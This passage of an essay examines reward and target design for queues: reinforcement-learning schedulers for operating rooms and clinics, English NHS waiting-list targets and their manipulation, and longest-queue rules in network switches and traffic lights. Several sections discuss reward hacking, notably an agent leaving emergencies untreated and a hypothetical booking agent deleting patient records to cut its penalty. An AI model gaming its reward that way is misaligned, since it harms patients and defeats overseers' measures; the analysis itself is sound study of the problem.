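When each minute of waiting has a fixed weight, a patient's priority doesn't rise with the time already waited. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) square the waiting time instead, so each extra minute counts more than the last, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty*. They simulate six operating rooms over a ten-hour day, divided into 100 six-minute slots. The day starts with 55 elective (planned) operations. About eight urgent patients arrive during the day, and on roughly 40% of days five emergency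 patients arrive together.

Each room is an agent, but all six share one policy, trained with PPO. When a room is free, the policy chooses a type of operation, and a fixed rule sends in the first patient in that type's queue. The state includes the earliest due time in each queue, so the agent can detect a long wait, which was impossible in the heart-scan laboratory. Starting an operation earns

reward = u − c × w²

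The value u is 8, 12, 30 or 50, depending on how long that kind of operation usually takes. The coefficient c is 0.002 for elective patients, 0.004 for urgent ones and 0.005 for emergencies. The wait w is counted in slots, from the planned start for elective patients and from arrival for urgent and emergency patients. The reward also includes a small penalty for overtime at the end of the day.

Suppose an urgent patient has waited 10 slots, or one hour, and an elective patient is 20 slots overdue. Both need operations of the same value that last 10 slots, and only one room is free. If the urgent patient goes first, the penalties are 0.004 × 10² = 0.4 for the urgent patient and 0.002 × 30² = 1.8 for the elective patient, a total of 2.2. If the elective patient goes first, the penalties are 0.004 × 20² = 1.6 for the urgent patient and 0.002 × 20² = 0.8 for the elective patient, a total of 2.4,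 so the urgent patient should go first.

If the elective patient is 30 slots overdue, the totals become 3.6 and 3.4, and the elective patient should go first. The order switches at 25 slots, or two and a half hours. Without the squares, the urgent patient would go first however overdue the elective patient was, because each slot of delay would add 0.004 for the urgent patient and 0.002 for the elective one.

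Over 500 simulated days, the agent earned an average reward of 773. The best of six fixed rules earned 759 by scheduling elective patients first, starting with the longest operations. The agent's average delay was 17.9 slots, or an hour and 47 minutes. Only the rule that follows the day's original plan had a shorter average delay, at 14.2 slots, but it completed fewer operations. Liu and colleagues count each slot that an elective operation starts early as a slot of delay, just as they do for late starts. This may be why the rules that favour short operations, which normally keep average waits low, had the longest delays, at over 33 slots.

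The reward omits patients who don't get an operation, and squaring makes this problem worse. A short operation on an urgent patient adds 8 to the reward, but the penalty exceeds 8 once the patient has waited 45 slots, or four and a half hours. After that, operating lowers the total reward, while leaving the patient untreated does not change it.

On days with an emergency, the rule that takes elective patients first earned a reward of 838, and the agent earned 814. But the rule left 7.5 of the day's 13 or so urgent and emergency patients without an operation, compared with 1.0 under the agent. A long elective operation earns as much reward as an emergency one, and the urgency coefficient doesn't apply to patients who never reach the operating room. An agent that learned to maximize this reward more fully might therefore treat fewer emergencies. A simple remedy would be to penalize each patient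 still waiting at the end of the day.

### Penalties that start at a deadline

A hospital may care most about whether patients are seen within a set time. Van der Vlugt, van Essen and colleagues (2024), in *Timeslot allocation for waiting list control*, build the penalty around such limits. They divide the time of one orthopaedic surgeon at the Sint Maartenskliniek, a hospital in Nijmegen, among nine queues, including first appointments, follow-ups and operations of differing urgency. A patient costs nothing until the wait reaches the queue's limit. From then on, each two-week period in which the patient is not seen costs

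ω × w/u

where ω is the queue's weight, w is the wait so far and u is the limit, both in periods. For an operation with a weight of 10 and a limit of two periods, the cost is 10 in the second period, 15 in the third and 20 in the fourth. The hospital also earns a fixed reward for each patient it sees.

The model applies a penalty in every period that a patient waits beyond the time limit. This penalty grows with the wait but levels off at three times the limit, because the model records no wait longer than that.

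The hospital told the researchers that operations mattered most, followed by follow-ups and then first appointments. The researchers then ran simulations and adjusted the weights until the schedules reflected those priorities. The final weights were 10 for operations, 3 for follow-ups and 0.5 for first appointments.

The delays fell mainly on first appointments. With the best method, the surgeon carried out 97% to 99% of operations within the limit but saw only 27% of first appointments in time. Under the hospital's existing fixed allocation, the surgeon did about as well on operations but saw only 3% of first appointments in time.

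That best method was a linear program, a standard optimisation technique that involves no learning, combined with a partly fixed schedule. The study also includes a reinforcement-learning method, least-squares policy iteration, which usually did worse than the linear program with the same costs. It also did worse than the hospital's fixed allocation for plans made more than ten weeks ahead. Its discount factor was only 0.6 per period, so a cost that begins 12 periods from now has about 0.2% of its full weight. Roughly the same discount factor had given the best policies in tests on a smaller problem.

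A penalty that starts at the deadline can lead a scheduler to make patients wait much longer within their limit. For follow-ups with a limit of 12 periods, the average wait was 0.23 periods, or about three days, under the fixed allocation and 7.62 periods, or 15 weeks, under the best method. Practically all of these patients were seen on time under both. Van der Vlugt and colleagues explain that waiting within the limit incurs no penalty, so the method delays these patients to see others on time. Whether that is sensible depends on whether a patient who waits 15 weeks is worse off than one who waits three days.

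### Long waits in the state but not urgency in the reward

*Behavior-aware deep reinforcement learning for multi-objective outpatient scheduling optimization* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent unusually detailed information. For each of six outpatient departments, the state includes the average wait and the 90th-percentile wait, which one patient in ten exceeds. The state also includes the priority class of the patient under consideration, but the reward has no weight for that class. A separate constraint requires each department to see higher-priority patients first.

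The reward combines penalties for idle consulting rooms and overworked doctors with a satisfaction score for each patient served. The score comes from prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people judge an outcome against a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If r is the wait a patient expects and w the actual wait, the score is

(r − w)^α when w is at most r
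−2.25 × (w − r)^β when w is greater than r

Both exponents lie between 0 and 1, so the agent has a strong incentive to see patients just before they have waited longer than they expected, but each further minute adds less to the penalty than the one before. With β = 0.5, one patient seen 60 minutes later than expected adds a penalty of 17, while two patients each seen 30 minutes later than expected add 25 in total. Squaring the excess wait reverses this, adding 3,600 for the single patient and 1,800 for the pair.

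Wan and colleagues argue that their reward steers the agent away from extreme waits. The reward's formula for served patients gives little support to this claim, although a smaller bonus for reducing dissatisfaction among people still waiting may discourage such waits. In their simulations, the longest wait fell from 82 minutes with a standard version of the same learning algorithm to 65 minutes with theirs. The average wait also fell, from 25 to 20 minutes, so the longest wait may have fallen simply because queues were shorter overall.

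### What the studies compared

To measure how much an urgency term helps, a study would need to train two agents that differ only in their reward, with one rewarded on queue length alone, and report waits separately for each level of urgency. None of these studies does both.

| Study | Waits by urgency class | Count-only agent | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee | Yes, in an appendix | No | The researchers, with no clinical source given |
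| Liu and colleagues | No, one average for all patients | No | The researchers, using hospital data and consulting work |
| Van der Vlugt and colleagues | Yes, for each queue | No, but they tested a fixed longest-queue rule | The researchers, by trial and error, from the hospital's stated priorities |
| Wan and colleagues | No, an average and a maximum | No | The researchers set starting values, which the algorithm adjusts; none is for urgency |

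The longest-queue rule comes closest to testing queue length as a measure. On a scaled-down version of the Nijmegen problem, it ranked third of four fixed rules, behind one that serves the queue with the highest total cost and another that picks the patients who most improve the objective immediately. This suggests that the costs include something queue length leaves out, though the researchers used those same costs to score every rule.

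Wan and colleagues compare reward designs more directly by retraining their agent with parts removed or replaced. The full version had an average wait of 19.6 minutes and a satisfaction score of 79.4 out of 100. Replacing the prospect-theory formula with a penalty proportional to the wait increased the average wait to 22.4 minutes and lowered satisfaction to 68.9. Removing the satisfaction term resulted in an average wait of 20.9 minutes and a satisfaction score of 65.3.

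Oddly, a penalty proportional to the wait produces a longer average wait than no waiting penalty. Random variation between training runs may be responsible, since the paper gives no standard deviations for this comparison. The satisfaction scores favour the full version because they are calculated with the formula in its reward. Wan and colleagues say the parts reinforce one another, but their figures suggest the opposite. Removing three parts one at a time lowers satisfaction by 10.5, 7.3 and 14.1 points, a total of 31.9, whereas removing all three together lowers it by only 17.6.

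*Operating Room Scheduling* (De Jong, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses integer programming rather than a learning agent to schedule operations, with data from the Erasmus MC hospital. It weights each type of operation by the estimated healthy life a patient loses per day of delay, measured in disability-adjusted life years, which combine early death with time spent in poor health. Doctors separately set a maximum wait for each patient, and exceeding it adds a penalty.

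De Jong compares this objective with one based on waiting time and another that minimises the worst-off patient's loss, and finds a trade-off between total health and fairness to individuals. Estimates of health loss give the weights a medical basis that the 30-to-1 ratio in the emergency department lacks. Somebody must still decide how heavily to weigh the penalty for exceeding a doctor's limit against the estimated health loss.

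### When the urgency label is wrong

All these rewards depend on the urgency label, which can be wrong. If a nurse places a level 1 patient at level 3, Lee and Lee's reward counts each minute of that patient's wait once instead of 30 times. More training cannot correct the mistake, because the agent receives the same penalties as for a true level 3 patient. The simulations do not test the effect of such errors, since they treat every label as correct. Lee and Lee also assume that a patient's level stays the same during the visit.

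In *Scheduling with Predictions*, Cho, Henderson and Shmoys (2022) study the problem mathematically for a radiologist with a pile of scans to read. Each scan is labelled urgent or non-urgent, and the label may come from the referring doctor or from image-recognition software. Their model has separate error rates for urgent cases labelled non-urgent and non-urgent cases labelled urgent.

Suppose 10 of 100 scans are urgent, and the labels miss 20% of the urgent ones and wrongly flag 10% of the others. Then 17 scans are flagged as urgent, but only 8 are, and 2 urgent scans are among the other 83. If the radiologist reads the flagged scans first and then the rest, each group in random order, a correctly flagged urgent scan has 8 others ahead of it on average, and a missed one has 58. With no labels and a random order, every scan would have 49.5 ahead of it on average.

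The labels reduce the average wait for urgent patients from 49.5 to 18, but the two urgent patients they miss wait longer than if nobody had sorted the scans. An average for urgent patients would not show this. Waits reported by label would not show it either, because those two would be counted as non-urgent.

Cho and colleagues reduce the damage by letting the radiologist put a scan aside if it turns out to be non-urgent. The radiologist learns a scan's true urgency after reading a fixed fraction of it. For a simplified case in which all scans take equally long and are available from the start, they prove that the best possible rule uses a threshold to decide when to put a scan aside. Setting false alarms aside also lets the radiologist reach the missed urgent scans sooner. Emergency staff could achieve something similar by reassessing people in the waiting room and updating their levels.

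### Do low-acuity patients wait indefinitely?

The other worry is that patients correctly labelled as low urgency may never be treated. This can happen under Lee and Lee's strict acuity rule, which discharged at most one level 5 patient at nine and ten arrivals an hour. At ten arrivals an hour, patients at levels 1 to 4 need 189 minutes of doctors' time each hour, but three doctors have only 180, so no time remains for level 5.

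The trained agent, by contrast, discharged patients at every level, and more at levels 1 and 2 than any of the rules did. This is evidence that an urgency-weighted reward doesn't have to leave the least urgent patients untreated. But the reward gives levels 3, 4 and 5 the same weight, so it doesn't favour treating level 5 last. With five different weights, the agent might have behaved more like the strict rule.

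The Nijmegen results are milder. First appointments had by far the lowest weight, and most missed the two-period limit, but their average wait was 3.8 periods, compared with 4.8 under the hospital's fixed allocation. The low weight did not lead to indefinite waits, probably because the penalty for a late appointment kept rising for some time and the surgeon had nearly enough capacity for everyone.

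A penalty that rises with the wait also offers some protection against wrong labels. In the operating-theatre example, an urgent patient wrongly classed as elective would, once more than two and a half hours overdue, go ahead of a correctly labelled urgent patient who had waited an hour. With a fixed penalty per minute, the mislabelled patient would never go ahead of the other.

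## English hospital waiting lists: people working to a target number

The hospital agents described so far all worked in simulations, but managers and surgeons in real English hospitals have also worked to a target for queue length. In 1997 the government set a target of cutting the number of people waiting for hospital admission in England by 100,000. The waiting list covered people who needed planned treatment under a consultant, a senior hospital specialist.

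The National Audit Office examined the results for Parliament in *Inpatient and outpatient waiting in the NHS* (2001). The list grew until 1998 and then shrank, and in May 2000 the Department of Health announced that the National Health Service (NHS) had met the target. The auditors could not check the starting figure, because the hospital data from 1997 no longer existed. By March 2001 about 1,007,000 people were on the list, but the number who had waited more than a year had risen from 30,000 in March 1997 to 42,000. Under the pledge, admitting somebody after 13 days counted as much as admitting somebody after 13 months, so the list could get shorter while long waits became more common. These figures alone don't show that the pledge caused the increase.

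Only 217 people had waited more than 18 months, the maximum wait promised separately in the Patients' Charter. Surgeons' accounts help explain how hospitals kept that number so low.

### One survey, two targets

Consultants decide the order of operations, and most class each patient as routine, soon or urgent. Under NHS principles, the most urgent patients go first, and time already waited matters only between patients of equal priority. The National Audit Office surveyed consultants in urology, orthopaedics, and ear, nose and throat surgery. Of the 558 who replied, nearly 300 (52%) said that working to waiting-list targets had made them treat patients out of clinical order in 1999–2000, and 113 (20%) said this had happened often. Of all those who reported treating patients out of order, 80% said that delaying treatment had worsened the condition of the patients who had to wait.

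The survey covered both targets, so its percentages combine the effects of shortening the list and avoiding waits over 18 months. The consultants' explanations point mainly to the time limit. They usually deferred an urgent patient because a less urgent one was about to reach 18 months. In one example, surgeons performed routine vasectomy reversals before bladder-tumour operations. In another, a non-urgent sinus patient displaced urgent cases three times.

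The pledge to shorten the list gave no particular reason to choose the vasectomy reversals. Either operation would lower the count by one, so the pledge favoured a reversal only if it took less theatre time. The 18-month limit favoured the reversal because of when the patient had joined the list, and neither target took the tumour into account.

It is sometimes sensible to treat patients out of clinical order. The National Audit Office notes that a short gap in a theatre's timetable may be long enough only for a simple operation. It adds that some routine patients might never be treated if surgeons always followed clinical priority. This happened to the least urgent patients in Lee and Lee's emergency department under the strict acuity rule. The 18-month limit gave routine patients some protection. The Department of Health maintained that, with the extra money and staff on the way, hospitals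 could meet the limit without distorting priorities, and that many consultants could shorten their longest waits by managing their lists better.

### Changing who is on the list

Hospitals could also shorten the inpatient waiting list without admitting anyone. Of the chief executives who answered a National Audit Office questionnaire, 46% had redefined how they counted inpatients during 1999–2000, for example by reclassifying some as "planned" admissions, which the list excludes. The list became shorter in 88% of these cases. Some of the redefinitions reflected real changes in medical practice, such as moving minor procedures from day surgery to outpatient clinics. Sixteen chief executives had changed the boundary between day surgery and outpatient care. In all but one of these cases, patients moved from one count to the other, so the inpatient list fell while the number of outpatients waiting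 more than 13 weeks rose.

Other changes were improper. The July 2001 report named six NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) that had inappropriately adjusted their figures, and the National Audit Office added three more in a follow-up report that December. According to Accountancy Age's *NHS waiting lists 'manipulated'* (2001), the adjustments affected some 6,000 patients and ranged from junior staff following incorrect procedures to deliberate manipulation. BBC News' *How the figures were fiddled* (2001) reports five altered records at University College London and an estimated 2,000 patients affected at South Warwickshire General Hospital in the five months from May 2000.

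Public Finance's *Bath review casts doubt on waiting lists* explains that the allegations centred on suspensions. A hospital may suspend patients who are on holiday, pregnant or not yet fit for surgery, and the list leaves them out until they are available again. This lowers the count whether or not the hospital had a good reason for the suspension. In March 2001 hospitals had 77,000 patients suspended, equal to about 8% of the list. The National Audit Office found that 48 trusts had suspended nobody, while five had suspended more than 30% of their patients.

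The National Audit Office recommended looking more closely at any trust with more than 10% of patients suspended and more than 2% waiting over a year. Thirteen trusts met both criteria. Nigel Crisp, then chief executive of the NHS, called manipulation rare but promised to punish it, and the government commissioned hospital-by-hospital spot checks from the Audit Commission, another public auditor (Hansard, 2002).

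### From a count to a time limit

By then the government had already changed its main target. In June 2001 it announced that it would build on the shorter list by cutting waiting times, according to the National Audit Office. The maximum wait for admission was to fall from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. A limit on each person's wait protects patients who can be left waiting too long when the target is the number on the list, but the consultants' survey had already shown that such a limit can put urgent patients at a disadvantage.

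Appleby, Boyle and colleagues (2005) surveyed consultants in four specialties at a small number of trusts for *Sustaining Reductions in Waiting Times*, a study for the King's Fund, a health charity. A third said waiting-time targets had made them treat patients out of clinical order. Of these, about 80% thought the delay had been clinically bad for the patients they put back, and about 40% saw some clinical benefit for the patients they brought forward.

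Consultants' answers varied widely between trusts. Where waits had long been short, only one consultant in 14 reported any distortion, compared with about 42% elsewhere. Appleby and colleagues found a plausible reason in their interviews. Hospitals with short waits could see everyone within a reasonable time, so they didn't need to delay one patient to keep another within the limit. But these trusts also had better information and planning, and the researchers call the survey results only indicative because the sample was so small. The fall from 52% in the earlier survey to a third in this one is weak evidence that matters had improved, both because of the small sample and because the two surveys covered different specialties.

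### Removals without a reported treatment

The NHS's formal target is still a time limit, which is to start treatment within 18 weeks for 92% of patients, but ministers often cite the length of the list as a sign of progress. The list now counts pathways, one for each referral that has not yet led to treatment or been closed for another reason, so a person with two conditions can appear twice. A pathway starts at the family doctor's referral, which is one reason the list is several times as long as the inpatient list of 2001.

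Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, noticed that the list was falling even though new referrals outnumbered completed pathways. In May 2025 hospitals reported 86 completions for every 100 referrals. The researchers worked out the difference as follows:

unreported removals = last month's list + new referrals − completed pathways − this month's list

Suppose a list starts the month at 1,000, gains 100 referrals and has 86 reported completions. It should end the month at 1,014. If the hospital reports 990, 24 pathways have left the list without appearing among the completions. Across England, an average of 244,578 pathways a month left this way from April 2023 to March 2025, or about 3% of the list. By comparison, the list fell by 29,814 between April and May 2025.

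Many unreported removals have legitimate causes. One is validation, in which staff check the list for invalid entries, such as duplicates and people who have recovered, moved abroad or paid for private treatment. In 2001 the National Audit Office recommended validating lists at least every six months, and found that each round typically led hospitals to remove or suspend 5–15% of patients. Validation also helps the people still waiting, because fewer admission slots go to patients who don't turn up. Another cause is a missed first appointment, which cancels a referral without completing the pathway. A third cause is late paperwork. If a hospital discovers in June that it treated somebody in April, the patient comes off the June list, but the June completions don't include the treatment.

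NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) examines the reasons for these removals. Hospitals had recorded a reason for 113,000 unreported removals in 2025, and in 49% of these cases the reason was that treatment had started, compared with 50% of reported completions. The similarity is reassuring, but these cases are only about 4% of a year's unreported removals and may not be typical. A broader check against hospital activity records found that at least 73% of unreported removals involved some outpatient or inpatient care, compared with at least 87% of reported completions.

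The 50% also shows that a completed pathway is often not a treatment. A pathway can end because a doctor decides against treatment, or because the patient declines it or dies. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS: Waiting Lists* (2026) gives 21.8 million removals for 2025/26, of which 18.6 million were completed pathways and 3.18 million were unreported. Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists: Unreported Removals* quotes the health minister Karin Smyth telling MPs that over 85% of removals result from "patient care", which matches the share of completed pathways. Her remark is defensible if care includes a consultation that ends in a decision not to treat, but it doesn't mean that 85% of these patients received treatment.

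### Why analysts and ministers disagree

Watson and Fisher conclude that hospitals have not reported enough care to explain the shorter list. NHS England replied in HSJ, a trade journal, that validation has a small effect and that the list fell because 2,300 more patients a day were receiving treatment than a year earlier. It has since pointed out that unreported removals made up 17% of all removals before the pandemic and only 14% since 2021.

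The two sides make different comparisons. Watson and Fisher compare the actual change in the list with what would have happened without unreported removals, when the list would have grown. NHS England compares how common these removals are now with the years before the pandemic, and they have not become more common.

Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* makes a third comparison, between the Labour government's first 18 months and the 18 months before. Unreported removals rose from 4.3 million to 4.6 million. Without that rise, the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000, so the extra removals account for two-thirds of the fall. Yet Sky News attributes only 17% of the list's change of direction to them and 83% to increased clinical activity. The 17% figure is probably so much lower because it compares the extra removals with all the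 extra activity, including the part that only kept pace with rising referrals.

Payments for validation have added to the suspicion. During 2025–26 hospitals received £33 for each additional "clock stop", the official end of a patient's wait, above an agreed baseline. The source for this figure is *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), a record of parliamentary answers that the Conservative MP Stuart Andrew sent to the statistics regulator. The government estimated that the first validation drive, from April to June 2025, led to about 250,000 more removals than in the same period a year earlier. Payments for the full year totalled £32.5 million, enough for about 986,000 clock stops at £33 each.

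Under official guidance, a clinician must agree before a hospital sends a patient back to the referring doctor, and the patient must receive a letter. But the government could not tell MPs how many pathways hospitals had removed through validation, and it gave no figures for patients removed by mistake or later restored. Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, agreed in July 2026 that the published statistics do not clearly separate patients who received treatment from those who left the list without it. The statistics also do not show who later returns.

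Validation doesn't explain every fall in the list. When the list shrank by 87,000 in November 2025, unreported removals were not unusually high, according to Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*. Nuffield Trust's *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* describes how these removals increased again as hospitals hurried to meet an interim target for March 2026, which was to have 65% of patients waiting no more than 18 weeks. Kuylen and Wellings report in *Waiting matters* that hospitals met the target and the list fell to 7.1 million, its lowest level since November 2022.

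The list was back up to 7.37 million by August 2026, according to *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million* (Turner, 2026). The rise may be partly seasonal. Tim Gardner of the Health Foundation, a research charity, says in *NHS waiting list rises for third time in four months* (Healthcare Management) that lists often grow at this time of year, but he is also concerned by the lack of sustained progress.

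### Three ways to lower a count

English hospitals have been able to lower the number on a waiting list by treating more people, treating people who are easier to treat first, or no longer counting some people. The targets were meant to make hospitals treat more people. Between 1998 and 2001 the Department of Health gave trusts an extra £737 million, which they spent mainly on additional clinics and theatre sessions. A learning agent can treat more people only by making better use of the resources it already has, for instance by filling rooms that would otherwise stand empty. It cannot open a theatre on a Saturday unless its designers have given it that option.

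Treating easier cases first is the shortest-first order from the three-patient clinic, and an agent can use it if it has some information about how long each patient will take. In a four-hour theatre session, eight half-hour procedures shorten the list by eight, while one complex joint replacement shortens it by one. The National Audit Office accepts that sessions devoted to minor procedures can be good practice when a trust needs to reduce its list. If complex cases accumulated as a result, auditors would find nothing wrong in the records, because everyone who left the list had been treated. A hospital would have to compare waits for long and short operations to notice the problem.

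An agent can stop counting people only if it controls the records or actions that change them. The heart-scan agent could not do this because it could only send patients in for scans. An agent that managed a hospital's bookings might be able to suspend patients, delay adding them to the list, or close a referral when a patient failed to answer a letter.

An agent that could delete patients' records from the list would have a strong incentive to do so if its reward were minus the queue length. If a patient would otherwise wait another 300 days, treating the patient or deleting the record today avoids 300 patient-days of penalty. Deletion also leaves the theatre free for somebody else, so it scores better. The saving is largest for the patients with the longest waits ahead of them. Even if a deleted patient's doctor makes a new referral 60 days later, the agent has avoided 60 days of penalty.

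A hospital can prevent this by keeping the agent from changing the records that determine its reward. The agent could still schedule the easiest patients first, because its function is to choose which patient is treated next.

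## Network switches and traffic signals: serving the longest queue

Hospital schedulers usually pick a patient or a type of patient, whereas network switches and traffic lights pick a line and let through whatever is at the front. In a network switch, serving the longest line can provably handle any steady load the switch can carry, but it can also leave a single packet waiting forever.

### A proof in favour of the longest queue

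A network switch forwards packets of data from several inputs to several outputs. *Achieving 100% Throughput in an Input-Queued Switch* (McKeown, Mekkittikul and colleagues, 1999) analyses a switch in which all packets have the same size and time is divided into equal slots. In each slot, an input can send at most one packet and an output can accept at most one. Each input keeps a separate line for every output, because in a single line a packet whose output was busy would hold up everything behind it. The switch uses a fixed rule, with no learning, to choose which lines send a packet in each slot.

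A switch could send as many packets as possible in every time slot, which lowers the number waiting fastest in the short run. But McKeown and colleagues describe a switch with three inputs and three outputs in which the backlog at one input can grow without limit under this rule, even though the switch has enough capacity for all the traffic. The rule depends only on whether each line is empty, so it gives a line of a thousand packets no priority over a line of one.

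Longest-queue-first adds up the queue lengths in each permissible combination of queues and serves the combination with the largest total. McKeown and colleagues prove that this keeps every queue stable, meaning that none grows without limit, as long as arrivals are independent from slot to slot and no input or output receives more packets on average than it can handle.

The proof uses the sum of the squared queue lengths. Sending a packet from a queue of ten reduces this sum by 100 − 81 = 19, while sending one from a queue of three reduces it by 9 − 4 = 5. Either way, the total number of waiting packets falls by one. Once the queues are long enough, longest-queue-first reduces the sum of squares faster on average than new arrivals increase it, so the queues tend to shrink.

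### One packet that never moves

A queue can be stable even if a packet in it is never served, because holding the same packet forever doesn't make the queue longer. Suppose an input has a quiet queue and a busy queue, each holding one packet that arrived in slot 0. The quiet queue never receives another packet, while the busy queue receives one at the start of every slot from slot 1 onwards.

At each decision, the busy line holds two packets and the quiet line holds one. Longest-queue-first therefore serves the busy line, which leaves one packet in each. The same thing happens in every slot, so the packet in the quiet line never leaves.

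McKeown and colleagues also study oldest-first, which serves the line whose front packet has waited longest. In slot 1 the two front packets have waited equally long, and we assume the busy line is served. In slot 2 the quiet line's packet has waited two slots and the busy line's front packet has waited one, so the quiet line is served. The table compares the rules after 1,000 slots.

| | Longest-queue-first | Oldest-first |
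|---|---|---|
| Packets left at the end of each slot | 2 | 2 |
| Wait of the packet in the quiet line | 1,000 slots so far | 2 slots |
| Wait of a typical packet in the busy line | 1 slot | 2 slots |
| Sum of all waits so far | 2,000 | 2,000 |

As in the clinic with equal treatments, a reward of minus the count would be the same under both rules.

Oldest-first has the same throughput guarantee as longest-queue-first. To prove this, McKeown and colleagues first show that oldest-first keeps waiting times from growing without limit. A queue gains at most one packet per slot, so if its front packet has waited 40 slots, at most 40 others can have joined behind it. Limiting the waits therefore also limits the queues. The rule still ignores urgency, since it treats a packet from an emergency call like any other packet of the same age.

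The lone packet starves permanently only because the busy line uses the input's full capacity. If the busy line missed two arrivals, the lone packet would go through, no matter how the switch broke ties. In a larger network, starvation can happen even when there is spare capacity.

Ji, Joo and Shroff (2010), in *Delay-Based Back-Pressure Scheduling in Multihop Wireless Networks*, simulate networks in which packets travel over several links and neighbouring links cannot transmit at the same time. In one simulation, a short transfer of ten packets competes with two continuous flows that run at about two-thirds of the highest rate the network can carry. Under a fixed rule that gives priority to links whose queue is much longer than the queue at the next hop, the last few packets of the short transfer remain stuck over a million slots, and their delay keeps growing. Under a rule based on delay,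 their delay stays close to zero. Engineers call this kind of starvation the last packet problem, because it affects the final packets of a transfer, which have nothing arriving behind them.

In another of their simulations, nine flows shared a network, and one sent occasional bursts that made up about one packet in 80. Average queue length was similar under both rules, and so, by Little's law, was average delay. But these averages hid much longer waits under the queue-based rule for the slowest packets of the bursty flow.

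Ji and colleagues prove that their delay-based rule can carry every load that the queue-based rule can, at least when routes are fixed. In the long run, the number of packets in a steady flow is proportional to their delay, so the two rules make similar choices. They differ when a line stops receiving packets, because its length stays the same while its front packet keeps getting older.

### The case for queue length at traffic lights

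A junction resembles a switch because a green light for one road means a red light for another, and a car alone on a side road is in the same position as the lone packet. Each change of the lights also wastes a few seconds while one road clears and the other starts moving, so changing them for every car would delay everybody.

Zheng and colleagues make the best argument for rewarding short queues at traffic lights, which is that summed queue length is equivalent to travel time. They used this equivalence to design LIT in 2019. LIT's agent observes the number of vehicles in each lane and which lights are green. It either keeps the lights as they are or moves to the next stage in a fixed order, and its reward is minus the number of queueing vehicles.

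Zheng and colleagues tested LIT in simulations with traffic recorded at five junctions in one Chinese city, three in another, and four on Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles. They compared it with IntelliLight, an earlier learned controller with a more complicated state and reward. LIT's average travel time was 12% to 53% shorter at all 12 junctions. The table gives average travel times in seconds for three larger road networks with traffic from the same places.

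| Controller | City A | City B | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 805 | 573 | 683 |
| Standard engineering formula | 440 | 419 | 831 |
| IntelliLight | 366 | 434 | 375 |
| LIT | 275 | 399 | 127 |

LIT and IntelliLight differ in more than their rewards, but another experiment changed only the reward. The average travel time was 31.7 seconds with queue length as the reward, 37.3 seconds with average waiting time, and 105.6 seconds with a measure of delay. Adding waiting time to the queue-length reward raised the average travel time to 34.9 seconds.

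This is good evidence that a queue count works well for average travel time. But the experiment used steady, equal traffic on every lane, so there was no quiet side road the agent could neglect. Zheng and colleagues also report only averages, because they found other measures gave similar results. LIT's fixed order of stages gives side roads some protection, because the agent can delay changing the lights but cannot skip a side road when it changes them.

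Newer controllers, some also based on queue length, have outperformed LIT. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Queue Length and Attention Mechanisms for Enhanced Traffic Signal Control Optimization*, found that a fixed rule that gives green to the longest queue outperformed the latest learned controllers on several real-world datasets. Their own learned controller, which uses queue length in both its state and its reward, did better still. Their proof of stability for the fixed rule is much weaker than the one for switches, because it only limits each queue to the number of vehicles that fit in the lane, which would be true under almost any rule.

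### Rewarding speed instead of short queues

A count of stopped vehicles omits cars that creep forward in heavy traffic, even though they are losing time too. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) compared queue length with 11 other rewards, some based on speed, in a simulation of a junction in Greater Manchester. For each reward, they trained ten agents and tested the best one in 100 half-hour simulations at each of three traffic levels. The table gives the average wait in seconds for some of these rewards and for a fixed rule.

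| Reward or rule | 1,714 vehicles an hour | 2,117 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short queues | 6.6 ± 0.5 | 9.0 ± 1.3 | 16.2 ± 5.1 |
| High average speed | 6.2 ± 0.4 | 8.6 ± 1.1 | 15.0 ± 3.4 |
| High average speed, multiplied by demand | 6.1 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 1.2 | 14.3 ± 5.0 |
| Little time spent stopped | 6.6 ± 0.5 | 11.9 ± 3.4 | 26.3 ± 4.6 |
| Many vehicles through the junction | 28.0 ± 9.4 | 51.2 ± 7.2 | 55.7 ± 7.0 |
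| Fixed rule: longest queue first | 6.3 ± 0.5 | 9.5 ± 1.9 | 21.3 ± 5.8 |

Rewarding speed gave slightly shorter average waits than rewarding short queues. The average also varied less from one half hour to the next, especially in heavy traffic, though multiplying speed by demand removed most of that advantage. The ± figures measure only this variation, not differences between drivers in the same half hour, so a car stuck on a side road would barely affect them.

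All six numbers reported for the queue-length reward are identical to those for a different reward, based on lost time divided by demand, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

Rewarding less time spent stopped worked badly in heavy traffic, even though this reward was the closest to what Cabrejas Egea and colleagues measured. They suggest this is because time spent stopped depends on earlier moments, while queue length and speed describe the present. The heart-scan laboratory had a similar problem, since the state there did not include waiting times.

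The fixed rule did well in light traffic but fell behind in heavy traffic, in contrast to the results of Zhang and colleagues. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues found that the rule ended a green light as soon as another queue became slightly longer, so it spent too much time changing signals.

### Why side roads wait longer

A wide road lets more cars through per second of green than a narrow one, so giving it green reduces the total number of waiting cars faster. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Function based adaptive network signal control with deep reinforcement learning*, show that the fastest way to reduce the summed queues is to give green to the traffic with the highest flow rate. Using squared queues instead leads to a rule that multiplies each flow rate by a difference in queue lengths.

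Suppose a main road can release 1.5 cars a second and a side road 0.5, and the roads beyond the junction are clear. While both have queues, a controller that maximizes the immediate drop in the number of waiting cars always chooses the main road. If it instead maximizes the drop in the sum of squared queue lengths, the side road gets a green light once its queue is more than three times as long as the main road's. This helps a long side-road queue, but a single car there still waits while the main road stays busy.

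Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, warn that rewards based on queue length can lead to intolerably long waits for some vehicles. At each step, they give their agent

reward = −(sum over waiting vehicles of 1 + α × (2d − 1))

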